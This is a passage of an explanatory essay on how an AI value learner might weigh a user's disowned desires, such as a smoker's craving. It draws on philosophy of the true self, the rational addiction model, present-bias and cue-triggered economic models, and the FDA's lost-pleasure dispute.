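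Watson can explain some cases like this. He observes that people can be as detached from attitudes absorbed in childhood as from their appetites. Someone whose parents taught him never to divorce may still recoil from divorce long after he has stopped seeing any reason to stay married. A gay man whose shame is left over from his upbringing may similarly value the relationships he is ashamed to want. But other people sincerely hold the values that condemn their desires. Big Think's *True Selves and Closet Cases* raises the question of whether the true self of a person with anti-gay values and gay desires lies in the values or the desires. Watson's theory favours the values. He concedes in a footnote to his introduction to *Free Will* that indoctrination is a problem for his account as well as for Frankfurt's.

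The philosopher Nomy Arpaly describes people whose considered judgements are worse than their impulses. The blog post *acting rationally* (2019) retells her example of Emily, a doctoral student in chemistry who believes she should finish her degree but is unhappy and unmotivated, and regards her urge to leave as weakness. If Emily is unhappy because the programme does not suit her, leaving could be more rational than staying. *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes Arpaly's claim that following one's best judgement can sometimes make a person "significantly irrational", though she does not advise people to act against it.

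Harman (2007), in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue*, takes up the better-known case of Huckleberry Finn. Huck believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but cannot bring himself to do it. His impulse is much better than his principles. But Huck's case concerns what is right, not what is good for Huck, so Emily's case is closer to Mara's.

Mara's disowning seems better founded than Pierpont's or Emily's. But all three reject a desire and do not want to act on it, so a test based only on whether a person disowns a desire can't distinguish them.

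A value learner might consider where the disowning came from. Killmister describes a theory of John Christman's in which the test is whether a person would feel alienated from a desire if she knew its origins. We could apply the same test to the disowning. Mara would probably go on rejecting her craving if she learned that her reason was fear for her lungs. But a devout man may know who taught him that homosexuality is a sin and be grateful to them, so his disowning could pass too. Mara may also have picked up some of her attitude from people who look down on smokers.

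Correcting false beliefs would help in some cases. Emily is mistaken about how well the doctorate suits her, and might stop resisting her urge to leave if she realized this. Some people who condemn their own homosexual desires might also change their minds. Others hold values that do not depend on any factual belief we could correct.

Where the desires lead seems to matter most. Pierpont's could lead to love and companionship, while Mara may get only a few minutes of relief from a cigarette she wanted because she passed a shop. I think most people would find this convincing, but it is a judgement about the worth of relationships and cigarettes, and it would hold whatever Pierpont or Mara thought of their desires.

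Observers can easily mistake such judgements for insight into who a person really is. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) argue that people's own moral judgements influence what they count as someone else's true self. *Addiction, Identity, Morality* reports a similar pattern in experiments with 3,620 participants. Americans who read about someone becoming addicted to drugs tended to see them as a different person afterwards, mainly because they thought the addict's moral character had got worse. These results are compatible with some desires really being a person's own. *Demystifying the Deep Self View* defends that idea and argues that some of its critics have unjustly dismissed what people say about feeling alienated from their desires. But a developer who disapproves of smoking and approves of same-sex relationships will find it easy to believe Mara and disbelieve Pierpont, and ought to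 have a better reason for doing so than their own moral views.

### The suffering of an unmet craving

Leaving a craving unmet can cause withdrawal, anxiety or misery, which matters on nearly every view. Hedonists count the pain directly, and Heathwood can count it because people are averse to it. Watson accepts that the discomfort gives a person a reason to act even if she sees no value in what she craves. But he describes it as a reason to get rid of the desire, whether by satisfying it or by other means, such as tranquillisers or cold showers. Killmister reports a related point from Michael Bratman, that someone who acts on a desire only to make it go away has not endorsed it in the way that self-government requires.

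The assistant has to consider both the craving and the distress of leaving it unmet. Suppose a nicotine patch would calm Mara just as well as a cigarette. If calm is all the cigarette would give her, the patch is as good and spares her lungs. If she would still miss the taste or the ritual, the theories disagree about how much that loss matters, though they agree about the calm. An assistant that gave her craving no weight, and so ordered neither cigarettes nor patches, could leave her in a wretched state that almost everyone thinks matters.

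### How much weight?

On Heathwood's view, Mara's disowned craving keeps its full weight if the cigarette really appeals to her, and the liberal account makes full weight a reasonable default. The assistant might still leave cigarettes off the order, because the harm to her health or her disgust could outweigh the craving. But this view awkwardly implies that satisfying the craving does her just as much good in itself as it would if she loved being a smoker.

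Giving the craving no weight suits a person who sees no reason at all to act on it, like Watson's man who blames the devil. It might also suit a doubly unwilling smoker, but it would mean giving Pierpont's desire no weight either.

Giving a disowned craving reduced weight makes more sense as a response to uncertainty than as an estimate of what the craving is worth. These arguments give no reason to think it is worth, say, 40 per cent of an endorsed one. But if the assistant thought it equally likely that Mara's craving counts fully and that it counts for nothing, it could reasonably give the craving half weight.

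The weight could also depend on something other than disowning, such as how much the cigarette appeals to her, how much she enjoys it, or whether she values smoking at all. Disowning would then be evidence about these things. This works better for Pierpont's case, since good evidence that a relationship would make him happy could outweigh his disowning the desire for one.

The most obvious other reason to discount a craving is that satisfying it causes harm, but that doesn't cover every case. In *Savulescu and Foddy* (2020), a University at Buffalo online discussion of the liberal account, Robert Kelly argues that an addiction need not be harmful. A woman might play a puzzle game every evening without losing money, sleep or friends, yet hate how often she feels drawn back to it. If an assistant should stop suggesting the game to her, the reason is how she feels about the craving.

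## What does the rational addiction model say about an addict's welfare?

An economist might object that the assistant doesn't need to ask how Mara feels about her craving. If she has already considered everything cigarettes do to her, including making her want more of them, then she must be better off buying them than not. The model in Becker and Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) leads to this conclusion, and it became economists' standard way to study addictive goods. Becker and Murphy claim that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that addicts have stable preferences and follow a consistent plan to satisfy them as well as possible over time.

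### How the model works

Utility is the number economists use for how well a person's preferences are satisfied. In the model, Mara's utility at any moment is u(y, c, S), where c is how much she smokes, y is everything else she consumes, and S is a stock that represents her past smoking. Smoking adds to the stock, and the stock wears off with time:

dS/dt = c − δS

The left side is the rate at which the stock changes, and δ is the rate at which it wears off. If a tenth of the stock wears off each day and Mara smokes ten cigarettes a day, her stock will settle at 100, because the ten she adds replace the ten that wear off. (The full version also lets her spend money to change the stock directly.)

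A larger stock of past smoking harms Mara. It damages her health, may reduce her earnings, and makes any given amount of smoking less satisfying (tolerance). But it also increases how much she gains from one more cigarette, so she can enjoy smoking less than she used to and still lose more by going without. Becker and Murphy also apply the model to beneficial addictions such as jogging and religion, where a larger stock benefits the person.

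Mara chooses her smoking for the rest of her life, within her budget, to make this total as large as possible:

U = ∫ e^(−σt) u(y, c, S) dt

The integral adds up Mara's utility from now until her death. The time discount rate, σ, determines how quickly later utility loses weight in the total. When Mara considers a cigarette, she compares its immediate benefit with its "full price", the shop price plus the money value of the harm it will do her later by adding to the stock.

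Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. This happens when

(σ + 2δ) α_cs > −α_ss

α_cs measures how much a larger stock adds to the value of an extra cigarette. α_ss is negative, and its size measures how steeply the harm from extra stock rises as the stock grows. Past smoking leads to more smoking if it raises the value of the next cigarette by more than it raises that cigarette's full price. Addiction is more likely when a person discounts the future heavily or when the effects of past smoking wear off quickly, because both make future harm matter less.

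Suppose δ is 0.5 and σ is 0.1. Mara is then potentially addicted if α_cs is more than about 0.91 times the size of α_ss. If σ rises to 0.5, the threshold falls to about 0.67. A less patient person can therefore become addicted to something that would not addict a more patient person with the same tastes.

### Escalation, cold turkey and unhappy addicts

Mara's smoking is in a steady state when c = δS, so that she smokes just enough to replace what wears off. If the steady state is stable, she returns to it after a small disturbance. But a strong enough addiction makes it unstable. Becker and Murphy's condition for this can be rearranged as

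(σ + 2δ) α_cs > −α_ss + δ(σ + δ)(−α_cc)

where α_cc is negative and measures how quickly extra cigarettes lose their value when she smokes more at once. This is the condition for addiction with a higher threshold. Near an unstable steady state, a stressful month that adds a little to Mara's stock will make her smoke more, which adds to the stock again. A bout of flu that keeps her from smoking could start a decline that ends in abstention. The model thus explains why few people smoke a small, constant amount for years. It also explains how temporary stress could leave someone with a lasting addiction. Becker and Murphy give the example of soldiers in Vietnam, although they acknowledge that most of those addictions did not last.

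The model also predicts that people end strong addictions by going "cold turkey", or stopping abruptly. When past smoking has a very large effect on the value of present smoking, there is a critical level of the stock. Keeping up her taste for cigarettes is worthwhile for Mara just above that level, where her best plan is to smoke heavily for a long time, but has little point just below it, where her best plan is to give up soon. A modest price rise can therefore switch her from the first plan to the second, and she stops at once, accepting a large, painful loss now for a larger gain later. Becker and Murphy conclude that we can explain why smokers quit this way without supposing that they have weak wills.

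Critics objected that an earlier version of the theory implied that addicts are happy. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because events such as a divorce or a death have made them unhappy, and that they would be unhappier still if someone stopped them using the drug. The accumulated stock of past consumption can also make them unhappy. After twenty years of smoking, Mara may be much worse off than if she had never started, but still gain from each cigarette she chooses to smoke.

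### What happens to the disowned craving?

*Smoking Internalities*, an article by the economist Jonathan Gruber for a Cato Institute magazine, describes the model's view of welfare before arguing against it. On this standard view, informed, rational people smoke only if the benefits to them exceed the costs, and addiction just adds future consumption to the calculation. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (Gruber and Köszegi 2001) explains that, if this view is right, governments should regulate or tax addictive goods only for the harm that users do to others. If the assistant accepted the model, it would have no reason to leave cigarettes off the order for Mara's own sake.

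Standard inverse reinforcement learning could easily lead to the same conclusion, because it also models people as maximising reward over time. If a developer included Mara's past smoking in the description of her situation, the program could explain her growing consumption without the assumption that she ever acts against her own plans.

The model represents Mara's craving as the extra value that past smoking gives to the next cigarette. An economist could also include her dislike of the craving, treating it like a smoker's cough, as another way the stock lowers her utility. But Mara would then have taken this dislike into account when she made her plan, and any cigarette she still smoked would be worth it to her despite it.

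The rational addiction model cannot represent an addict's wish that her craving not move her to act. In the model, she does whatever best satisfies all her preferences together, so she can't side with one desire and be defeated by another. Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts could have the same utility function if they used the same amount of the drug in the same circumstances. Becker and Murphy contrast their model, in which a person has a single plan, with theories in which different personalities fight for control of a person's behaviour. In those theories, the personality that wants to stop drinking may join Alcoholics Anonymous to weaken the one that wants to drink.

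Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. They think both groups will make the change when they find a way to do it whose long-term benefits sufficiently outweigh its short-term drawbacks. On this view, when Mara says she wants to quit, she is wishing for different circumstances. She might try a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, and fail each time because she hasn't yet found a method that makes stopping easy enough. The model also allows her to wish for a different past, since she would be better off with a smaller stock.

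Some smokers who say they want to quit probably mean only that quitting is hard. A man who would take a painless cure tomorrow, but thinks withdrawal would spoil a year he wants to enjoy, is describing a trade-off. But if Mara disowns her craving, she is also objecting to the desire that moves her to smoke tonight. An assistant that treated every wish to quit as a complaint about how hard it is to quit would miss this objection.

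### Do smokers look ahead?

The model predicts that if Mara learns that cigarettes will cost more next year, she will smoke less now, because her habit will be more expensive to keep. Theories in which addicts are myopic, meaning that they ignore the future, don't predict this. In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) tested the prediction with cigarette sales and prices in American states from 1955 to 1985, and found that people bought fewer cigarettes when the next year's price was higher. The long-run response to price was also almost twice the short-run response.

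In Clement's *Interview with Kevin Murphy* (2009), Murphy later put the estimate at about 0.7 or 0.75, on a scale where 0 means smokers ignore future prices and 1 means they respond as much as the model predicts. He called this a "75 percent victory" for the model.

Gruber and Köszegi found serious problems with the test. It required smokers to forecast prices a year ahead, but states had enacted only 8 of the 160 tax changes between 1973 and 1996 that far in advance. Also, if taxes rose gradually in states where smoking was already falling, smokers would appear to anticipate higher prices even if they did not. When Gruber and Köszegi allowed for a separate trend in each state, the result reversed, and higher taxes next year went with higher sales this year.

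Gruber and Köszegi designed a better test, using the months between a state's enactment of a cigarette tax rise and the date it took effect, when smokers could know about the rise but weren't yet paying it. Sales figures were misleading because people stocked up. After California announced a rise of 25 cents a pack in November 1988, sales jumped from 6.68 packs per person that month to 8.71 in December, then fell to around 6. The researchers therefore turned to birth records from 1989 to 1996, which reported how much mothers smoked. Mothers cut down before the tax rises took effect, by about 1.8 per cent for a rise big enough to add 10 per cent to the price. The effect remained when the researchers allowed for state trends.

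Women who have just given birth are not typical smokers, and some may have under-reported their smoking. But the result is good evidence that at least some smokers look ahead. Becker and Murphy had also cited the response to health warnings. Eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, Americans were smoking about a third less per person than researchers estimated they otherwise would have.

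However, people can look ahead without planning consistently. A consistent planner does later what she now plans to do, unless she learns something new. Suppose Mara has a present bias, meaning that whenever she makes a decision, she gives extra weight to the immediate moment. In January she hears that cigarettes will cost more from March. She expects to smoke less then, so she cuts down a little now because there is less point in keeping up the habit. In March, she may still smoke more than she planned. Gruber and Köszegi built a model of people like this. They could not distinguish it from Becker and Murphy's model with their data, but their model justifies a higher tax.

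There is some direct evidence that smokers' plans go wrong. Gruber and Köszegi cite a survey of American high school seniors who smoked, in which 56 per cent said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 per cent had quit by then. Consistent planners might misjudge how hard it is to quit, but Becker and Murphy's planners know how their habit will develop and should not be wrong by so much.

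### Can the model support a claim about welfare?

The economist Ole Rogeberg thinks we can learn very little about addicts' welfare from the model's predictions, however good they are. Rogeberg (2004), in *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously*, points out that smokers in the model plan their consumption moment by moment for the rest of their lives, using precise estimates of future prices, social norms and regulations. People's responses to health warnings show that they give some thought to the future, but not that they can plan in this way. In laboratory experiments, people solve such planning problems badly.

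Many economists would reply that people need only behave as if they had solved the problem. Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge theories by their predictions rather than by the realism of their assumptions. Rogeberg answers that this defence doesn't extend to welfare, and says Friedman warned against drawing conclusions about welfare from a theory's success in prediction. If people behave as if they were solving a certain problem, their choices are best for them only if they really face that problem.

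In a discussion hosted by the statistician Andrew Gelman (2009), Rogeberg points out that someone might predict very well how a rubber ball bounces by assuming that it is trying to minimise unpleasant pressure inside it, yet we would learn nothing about the welfare of rubber balls. Unlike a ball, Mara has a welfare and makes choices, so her behaviour must be some evidence of what is good for her. But the analogy shows that a model can fit her behaviour well and still be wrong about why she smokes.

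Rogeberg also calls the theory unfalsifiable, because economists can add stocks or change how those stocks behave to produce rising, falling, cyclical or even chaotic consumption. This goes too far because, as a commenter in the same discussion replies, the model makes a definite prediction about future prices that could have turned out false. The commenter regards perfect planning as a mathematical convenience.

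The best defence of the model is that it is a useful simplification, and Rogeberg accepts part of this. *A defence of absurd theories in economics* (Rogeberg and Nordberg, 2005) allows that a theory with bizarre assumptions can help economists summarise facts and reason about them, as long as they derive only what follows from those facts. A finance ministry could therefore use the model to estimate how much a tax rise would reduce smoking, but it would need further evidence to say whether smokers would be worse off. In *Rational addiction theory*, a survey of academics who had written about the theory, most respondents called the literature a success story but thought the empirical evidence was weak.

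Murphy makes a simpler point in the interview, which doesn't assume lifetime planning. He says most people who quit smoking do so because they worry about their health, their children or the expense, not because they don't enjoy it. Some of the drug users Kennett and colleagues interviewed, though, no longer enjoyed their drug at all. If Mara does enjoy cigarettes, an assistant that treated her purchases as meaningless would overlook a benefit to her. If she smoked less after hearing about a tax rise, the assistant could infer that she cares what her habit will cost her next year, but not that she had planned tonight's cigarette before the craving began.

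## What changes when economists allow for temptation and cues?

In Becker and Murphy's model, a smoker makes one plan and sticks to it. Economists who found this implausible kept much of the model, including the assumption that she looks ahead, but changed how she chooses. Some had her give too much weight to the present. Others let cues, such as the smell of smoke outside a pub, make her smoke regardless of what she prefers. In both kinds of model, Mara can smoke a cigarette that isn't worth it to her, and the economist has to decide which of her conflicting preferences to count.

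### Present bias

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, use a formula that Phelps and Pollak devised in 1968 to describe how much people care about later generations. The economist David Laibson later applied it to self-control. At time t, a person values the rest of her life as

U_t = u_t + β(δu_(t+1) + δ²u_(t+2) + …)

where u_t is her utility in period t. The factor δ represents ordinary time discounting, which shrinks utility by the same proportion for each period of delay. The factor β represents present bias. It shrinks everything after the present moment by the same amount, however far away it is. If β is 1, the person plans consistently. If β is less than 1, she can change her mind just because a choice has moved from the future into the present.

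Suppose a cigarette tomorrow evening would give Mara 10 units of pleasure and do her 12 units of harm later. Her β is 0.7, and δ is 1, so there is no other time discounting. Today, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so β reduces the pleasure to 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the harm to 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, and she prefers to abstain. Tomorrow evening, the pleasure will be immediate and count as 10, but the harm will still count as 8.4, so she will smoke.

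She ignores 3.6 units of harm when she lights up. Economists call this an internality, harm that a person does to her future self and ignores when choosing. If someone charged her 3.6 on the spot, the cigarette would be worth 10 − 3.6 − 8.4 = −2 to her, the same as if she counted the full harm (10 − 12). A charge of just over 1.6 would stop this particular cigarette, but a charge of 3.6 would make all her choices match her plans. After a dreadful day, when a cigarette would give her 13 units of pleasure, she would pay the charge and smoke, a choice she would have agreed with in advance.

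This correction changes only the weight of the harm. The 10 units of pleasure still count in full, so Mara's craving isn't down-weighted. The woman who hates being drawn back to a puzzle game has no internality to correct, because the game is harmless. A plan to abstain also doesn't show that Mara disowns her craving, since she might have made the plan only to protect her lungs. A contented pipe smoker could endorse his craving and still smoke one more pipe each night than he had planned.

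Whether people know about their own bias also matters. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare "naifs", who expect to follow their plans, with "sophisticates", who know they won't. Suppose quitting would cause Mara 10 units of misery on the day she does it, and each day she waits adds 2 units of harm. Quitting tomorrow would bring 12 units in total, but today she counts them as only 8.4, which is less than 10, so she decides to wait. Tomorrow she will face the same choice, so a naive Mara can put off quitting indefinitely while sincerely intending to quit the next day. A sophisticated Mara will quit today if she expects that she would otherwise wait three days or more, because a three-day wait brings 16 units, which she counts as 0.7 × 16 = 11.2, more than the 10 from quitting now.

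Knowing about the bias can also make Mara more likely to smoke. If she is sure she will smoke for years whatever she does tonight, she has less reason to abstain tonight. But O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that, in realistic conditions, self-control problems are a plausible cause of severely harmful addictions only if people are at least partly unaware of those problems. They suggest that strong temptations in youth could start addictions that people unaware of their bias then never quit.

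### A tax on ignored harm

Gruber and Köszegi used their present-bias model to calculate the cigarette tax that would best serve smokers' long-run preferences, meaning their preferences with β set to 1. They estimated that each pack costs a smoker $30.45 in lost life. They based this on standard estimates of the value of a life and on evidence that smokers die 6.1 years early on average. They left out coughing and other illnesses that don't shorten life.

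They assumed a modest bias, with β at 0.9 over a month. A smoker would then ignore a tenth of the harm, or about $3 a pack. The best tax is less than $3 because they also assumed that smokers are sophisticated and already smoke a little less to restrain their future selves. The difference depends on how quickly the effects of past smoking wear off and how strongly past smoking drives present smoking. They could not measure these precisely, so their estimates of the best tax ranged from 33 cents to $2.89 a pack. They rejected the lowest estimate because smokers in their data adjusted to price changes too quickly to fit it. They concluded that the tax should be at least about a dollar a pack higher than the rational addiction model would justify. The average American tax at the time was 65 cents.

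The figure depends on the assumed bias, which Gruber and Köszegi's data could not confirm. It also depends on their decision to count smokers' long-run preferences, though a small tax would help whether they counted those or smokers' present preferences. Even as Mara lights up, she wants her future self to smoke less. A small tax would achieve that, and she would lose almost nothing by smoking slightly less tonight, provided the government returned the revenue to smokers. With a larger tax, her interests tonight would conflict with her long-run interests. Gruber and Köszegi note that the best tax would be somewhat lower if they counted the preferences smokers have on the day it begins.

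### Cold and hot modes

*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) starts from the premise that addicts often use drugs by mistake. *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002) details an earlier version of the model, in which a person chooses in either a cold or a hot mode. In the cold mode, Mara considers all her options and their consequences, including the risk that smoking now will make her lose control later. In the hot mode, she smokes regardless of her preferences. Cues can put her into the hot mode, and are more likely to do so the more she has smoked in the past.

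Mara can't choose her mode, but her choice of where to spend the evening affects her chance of entering the hot one. Suppose again that a cigarette would leave her 2 units worse off overall. If she has a 40 per cent chance of entering the hot mode at the pub and a 10 per cent chance at home, her expected loss is 0.8 units at the pub and 0.2 at home. Leaving aside the effect on later evenings, she should go to the pub if she would enjoy it over 0.6 units more than staying in. So if she goes and smokes, she may still have wanted to abstain and thought the risk was worth taking.

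Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, so they need a good reason to call a choice a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, give the example of American visitors to London, who are often hurt because they look left before stepping into the road. The visitors know the traffic comes from the right, and stepping out doesn't show that they want to be hit.

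Bernheim and Rangel use brain science to argue that taking drugs can be a similar mistake. In their account, one brain system learns from experience how much pleasure to expect from a choice. Addictive drugs interfere with this learning, so the system forecasts far more pleasure than the drugs deliver. This is the same dopamine system that Robinson and Berridge hold responsible for "wanting". Bernheim and Rangel also mention that addicts sometimes call a relapse a mistake even while it is happening, and that reminding them of consequences they already know can help them abstain.

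An exaggerated forecast can still lead to a good choice. If Mara expects 20 units of pleasure and gets 10, she is right to smoke as long as the harm is less than 10. In the model, hot-mode smoking is a mistake only if she would have abstained in the cold mode. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that regular coffee drinkers may make the same choice in both modes, and so make no mistake. Frankfurt's willing addict would also make no mistake. Bernheim and Rangel accept that by this standard it would be good to invent a drug like soma, which keeps people blissfully happy in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, though they admit this is controversial.

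The model can therefore distinguish some willing addicts from unwilling ones who use the same amount, which Becker and Murphy's model cannot do. But it distinguishes them by what they would choose when calm, which may not reflect what they think of the craving itself.

### Policies that burden addicts

A tax that would help a present-biased smoker can hurt one in the hot mode without any benefit. If Mara would smoke at any price, a tax of 3.6 takes her money without preventing the harm. The tax does discourage smoking in the cold mode, but that smoking was not a mistake. Even if the government returns the money, it may take it from her when she has lost control and give it back when she is calm. In their 2002 paper, Bernheim and Rangel show that under some assumptions, not taxing the drug is better than taxing it at any rate, and subsidizing it might be better still.

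Bernheim and Rangel also doubt the value of punishing users, since penalties act like a price rise. But a ban makes drugs harder to find as well as more expensive, which could help someone whose hot mode passes before she finds a seller. They prefer licensed sales in which people can give up in advance their right to buy in a later period. Mara could then block purchases she expected to regret, while contented users could go on buying. They also favour warnings with disturbing pictures, which could remind a smoker of the consequences just as she reaches for the packet.

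The case against taxes depends on the extreme assumption that price has no effect in the hot mode. Even after a sample dose, which Bernheim and Rangel regard as a powerful cue, Hart's cocaine smokers still responded to the alternative they were offered. Perhaps none of them was in the hot mode, but price probably still matters somewhat to people with strong cravings. Bernheim and Rangel suspect that a small tax would help if hot-mode users responded to it enough, but they still expect large taxes to do harm if users respond more when calm than in the hot mode.

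### Why count the calmer preference?

Mara's desire to smoke at nine in the evening is as real as her desire that morning to abstain. Gruber and Köszegi justify favouring the morning preference by imagining that she could vote today on a cigarette tax that starts tomorrow, because her long-run preferences would decide her vote. But this shows only what she would choose in advance, and a sceptic can ask why such choices should have more authority than choices made in the moment.

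Bernheim and Rangel offer an argument based on how many days Mara holds each preference. On every day before Friday, she weighs the pleasure and harm of Friday's cigarette as 10 against 12. She weighs them as 10 against 8.4 only on Friday evening. If an economist gives some weight to her preferences on each day and lets no single day dominate, the result over a long life will be close to her long-run preferences. A similar argument favours the cold mode if hot moments take up very little of her life.

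However, Friday evening is also when Mara would enjoy the cigarette, so it isn't obvious that a value learner should give her preferences on other days more weight than her preference that evening. Planning ahead can make people too strict with themselves. Suppose a man plans every morning to work late but goes out with his friends every evening instead. Those evenings may be the best part of his life, yet the present-bias model could treat them as overindulgence.

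The argument from mistakes is stronger when there is evidence that something has gone wrong in the brain. It is harder to make for present bias, because a β below 1 could be an error or just describe how much Mara cares about tonight. Bernheim and Rangel criticise other behavioural economists for adopting the long-run standard too casually and report that sceptics still see no reason to give short-run preferences zero weight.

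Bernheim and Rangel also see a political danger. If officials can overrule people's choices about drugs in the name of their "true" interests, they might do the same with books, religion or sexual orientation. Psychiatrists, they point out, once classified homosexuality as a disorder. They therefore want strong scientific evidence, from something other than choices, before anyone treats a choice as a mistake. This standard handles the case of Pierpont, the preacher who fought his desire for men, better than a test of disowning does, because his rejection of the desire is no evidence that his brain exaggerated how good a relationship would be.

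Other critics doubt that economists can find people's corrected preferences. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, describes an objection by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden. They think the idea assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, whose preferences the rest of the mind distorts, and they see no plausible psychological theory that supports such an agent. They suggest that economists may instead be adjusting people's preferences to fit economic models. Beck thinks this would impose the planner's standards on everyone else.

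The philosopher Daniel Hausman replies with the example of a woman who goes on sugar binges. She cares about her health, knows the binges are bad for it and regrets them. Hausman thinks these attitudes are enough to tell us that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were rational, so we need not suppose there is a second woman inside her. Beck develops this reply by defining a person's corrected preferences as those she would have if her attitudes met the requirements of rationality, such as consistency.

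But Mara could make her attitudes consistent either by no longer wanting cigarettes or by no longer minding that she smokes, and consistency alone doesn't favour either change. If she disowns her craving, though, she has sided against it, and an economist who counts her plan to abstain can appeal to her own view of the conflict, which neither β nor the hot mode represents.

### The dispute over lost pleasure

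A 2009 US law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) broad authority over tobacco, and major federal rules must come with an estimate of their costs and benefits. In the 2010s, when the FDA estimated the health benefits of getting smokers to quit, it subtracted an amount for the enjoyment they would lose. Economists call this enjoyment consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to a buyer and what she pays. If Mara would pay up to $12 for a pack that costs $8, her surplus is $4.

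The first of these disputes concerned a rule requiring graphic warnings on cigarette packets, which the FDA proposed in November 2010. According to slides by Economics for Health (2012), the agency initially assumed that smokers' lost satisfaction would cancel out half the value of longer, healthier lives. It considered several scenarios for the final rule in August 2011. A grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, puts the reduction in benefits under that rule at between 76 and 93 per cent. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Top Economists Tell FDA Its…* puts it at more than 50 per cent. When the FDA proposed to regulate all tobacco products in 2014, it cut the estimated benefits by 70 per cent, so $100 of better health counted as $30.

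A group of economists objected that smokers had never made the kind of choice this calculation assumes. HealthDay's *'Lost pleasure'* (2014) summarises their reasons. Most people start smoking when they are young and not fully aware of the risks or of addiction. They continue for immediate gratification and later regret it. Most say they want to quit, and many don't find smoking pleasurable. The campaign group added that the FDA's method was upside down, because a policy that reduced smoking more would have a higher cost in lost pleasure. That cost would rise, but so would the health benefits. If lost pleasure always offsets 70 per cent of the health benefit, a rule with twice the health benefit still has twice the net benefit.

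The point about youth is strongest for people who have not started. In a public comment, the UCSF Center for Tobacco Control Research and Education (2014) noted that the FDA's reduction also covered would-be smokers. If a warning stops a teenager from ever smoking, she never acquires a craving that could go unsatisfied. It is less clear what the point shows about a man of fifty who started at fifteen, because he may still enjoy the cigarettes he smokes now, even though his first ones may have been a mistake.

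The appeal to immediate gratification is weaker than it looks. In the simple present-bias example, Mara smokes only if the pleasure is at least 8.4 units, because she discounts the 12 units of later harm to 8.4. If she stops, she avoids 12 units of harm but loses at least 8.4 units of pleasure, which is 70 per cent of the health gain. If the pleasure is 10 units, as in the original example, the loss is 83 per cent. With β at 0.9, it would be at least 90 per cent. These sums leave out the price of cigarettes and the way one cigarette leads to another, which could make smoking much worse for her. But present bias alone is no reason to assume that the lost pleasure is small.

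The critics have a stronger case if many smokers enjoy cigarettes very little, or if cues make them smoke when they would get little out of it. The loss could also be mostly withdrawal, which passes. A report for ASPE, the US health department's planning and evaluation office, separates withdrawal from the loss felt by people who go on missing cigarettes. For people whose main cost is withdrawal, the loss is small compared with the health gain. Even for those who go on missing cigarettes, it is 20 to 25 per cent of the gain, far below the FDA's estimates. The report also projects little or no lasting loss for people who quit because of a regulation. These figures come from worked examples of possible regulations, so they show how an agency could count lost pleasure, not how the FDA later counted it.

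We also can't infer the size of the loss from the fact that most smokers want to quit. If Mara wants to quit only because of her lungs, she may still miss the pleasure. If she disowns her craving, Heathwood would still count the cigarette's appeal, while someone who thinks disowning matters in itself might count less of it. The economists' other objections don't depend on whether disowning a craving matters in itself.

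### Do cigarette taxes make smokers happier?

Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, used people's reported happiness to try to choose between the models. In the rational addiction model, a higher tax makes smokers worse off. In the present-bias model, it can make sophisticated smokers better off by helping them control themselves. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, it makes smokers worse off because it can't restrain them in the hot mode.

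The researchers used national surveys from the United States between 1973 and 1998 and from Canada between 1985 and 1998, periods when states and provinces changed their cigarette taxes at different times. They used age, income, education and other characteristics to predict how likely each person was to smoke, then checked whether a tax rise changed the happiness of likely smokers compared with unlikely smokers. They relied on predicted rather than actual smoking because taxes affect who smokes, and someone who quits because of a tax may be one of the people it helps most.

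People likely to smoke were less often unhappy when cigarette taxes were higher. In the United States, a tax rise of 10 cents a pack went with a fall of about 1.5 percentage points in the share who were unhappy. In Canada, the fall was about 0.5 points for 10 Canadian cents. Public spending funded by the taxes does not seem to explain the result, which changed little when the researchers controlled for petrol, alcohol and sales taxes and for total state revenue. The result also held when they controlled for separate trends in each state.

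The effects are suspiciously large, however. In the American data, a 50-cent tax reduced unhappiness among likely smokers by about as much as moving from the bottom quarter of incomes to the top. Gruber and Mullainathan calculate that, on these figures, cutting smoking by 60 per cent would remove all unhappiness among American smokers, which is hard to believe. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, though something else that mattered to likely smokers may have changed when taxes rose.

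If cigarette taxes do make smokers happier, that counts against the rational addiction model and against a cue model in which price has no effect on people who have lost control. Gruber and Mullainathan think it supports the view that smokers are present-biased and know it, since a naive smoker would see the tax only as an extra cost. It also gives Mara's assistant some reason to take seriously her plan to smoke less, even if her purchases contradict it. But the surveys show only an average effect, so a tax could make many smokers happier while a pipe smoker who endorses his craving just pays more for his tobacco.

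## How can a formal model of values down-weight a disowned craving?

A developer who wants Mara's attitude to her craving to affect what the assistant buys has to include that attitude in the model. Present bias changes only the weight of later harm, and the hot mode only marks some choices as mistakes. Suppose that one evening Mara's pull to smoke has a strength of 5 and her pull to quit a strength of 3. An assistant that simply compared them would order cigarettes. It could instead record that she would rather have other preferences, treat the craving as a burden on her, or reduce the 5 to reflect her attitude to the craving. Each option has a corresponding formal model, and the models lead to different decisions about the order.

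### Preferring to have other preferences

In 1974, the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey proposed that an unwilling addict has preferences among her own preferences. His version of decision theory made this easy to express because a person ranks propositions, which can describe anything, whereas in Leonard Savage's version she ranks acts and their consequences but not states of the world. "Mara prefers smoking to abstaining" is a proposition, so Mara can rank it against others.

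If S is smoking, A is abstaining and ≻ means that she prefers the first to the second, her position is

S ≻ A, but (A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A)

She prefers smoking, but she would prefer to prefer abstaining. This is close to Frankfurt's second-order volition.

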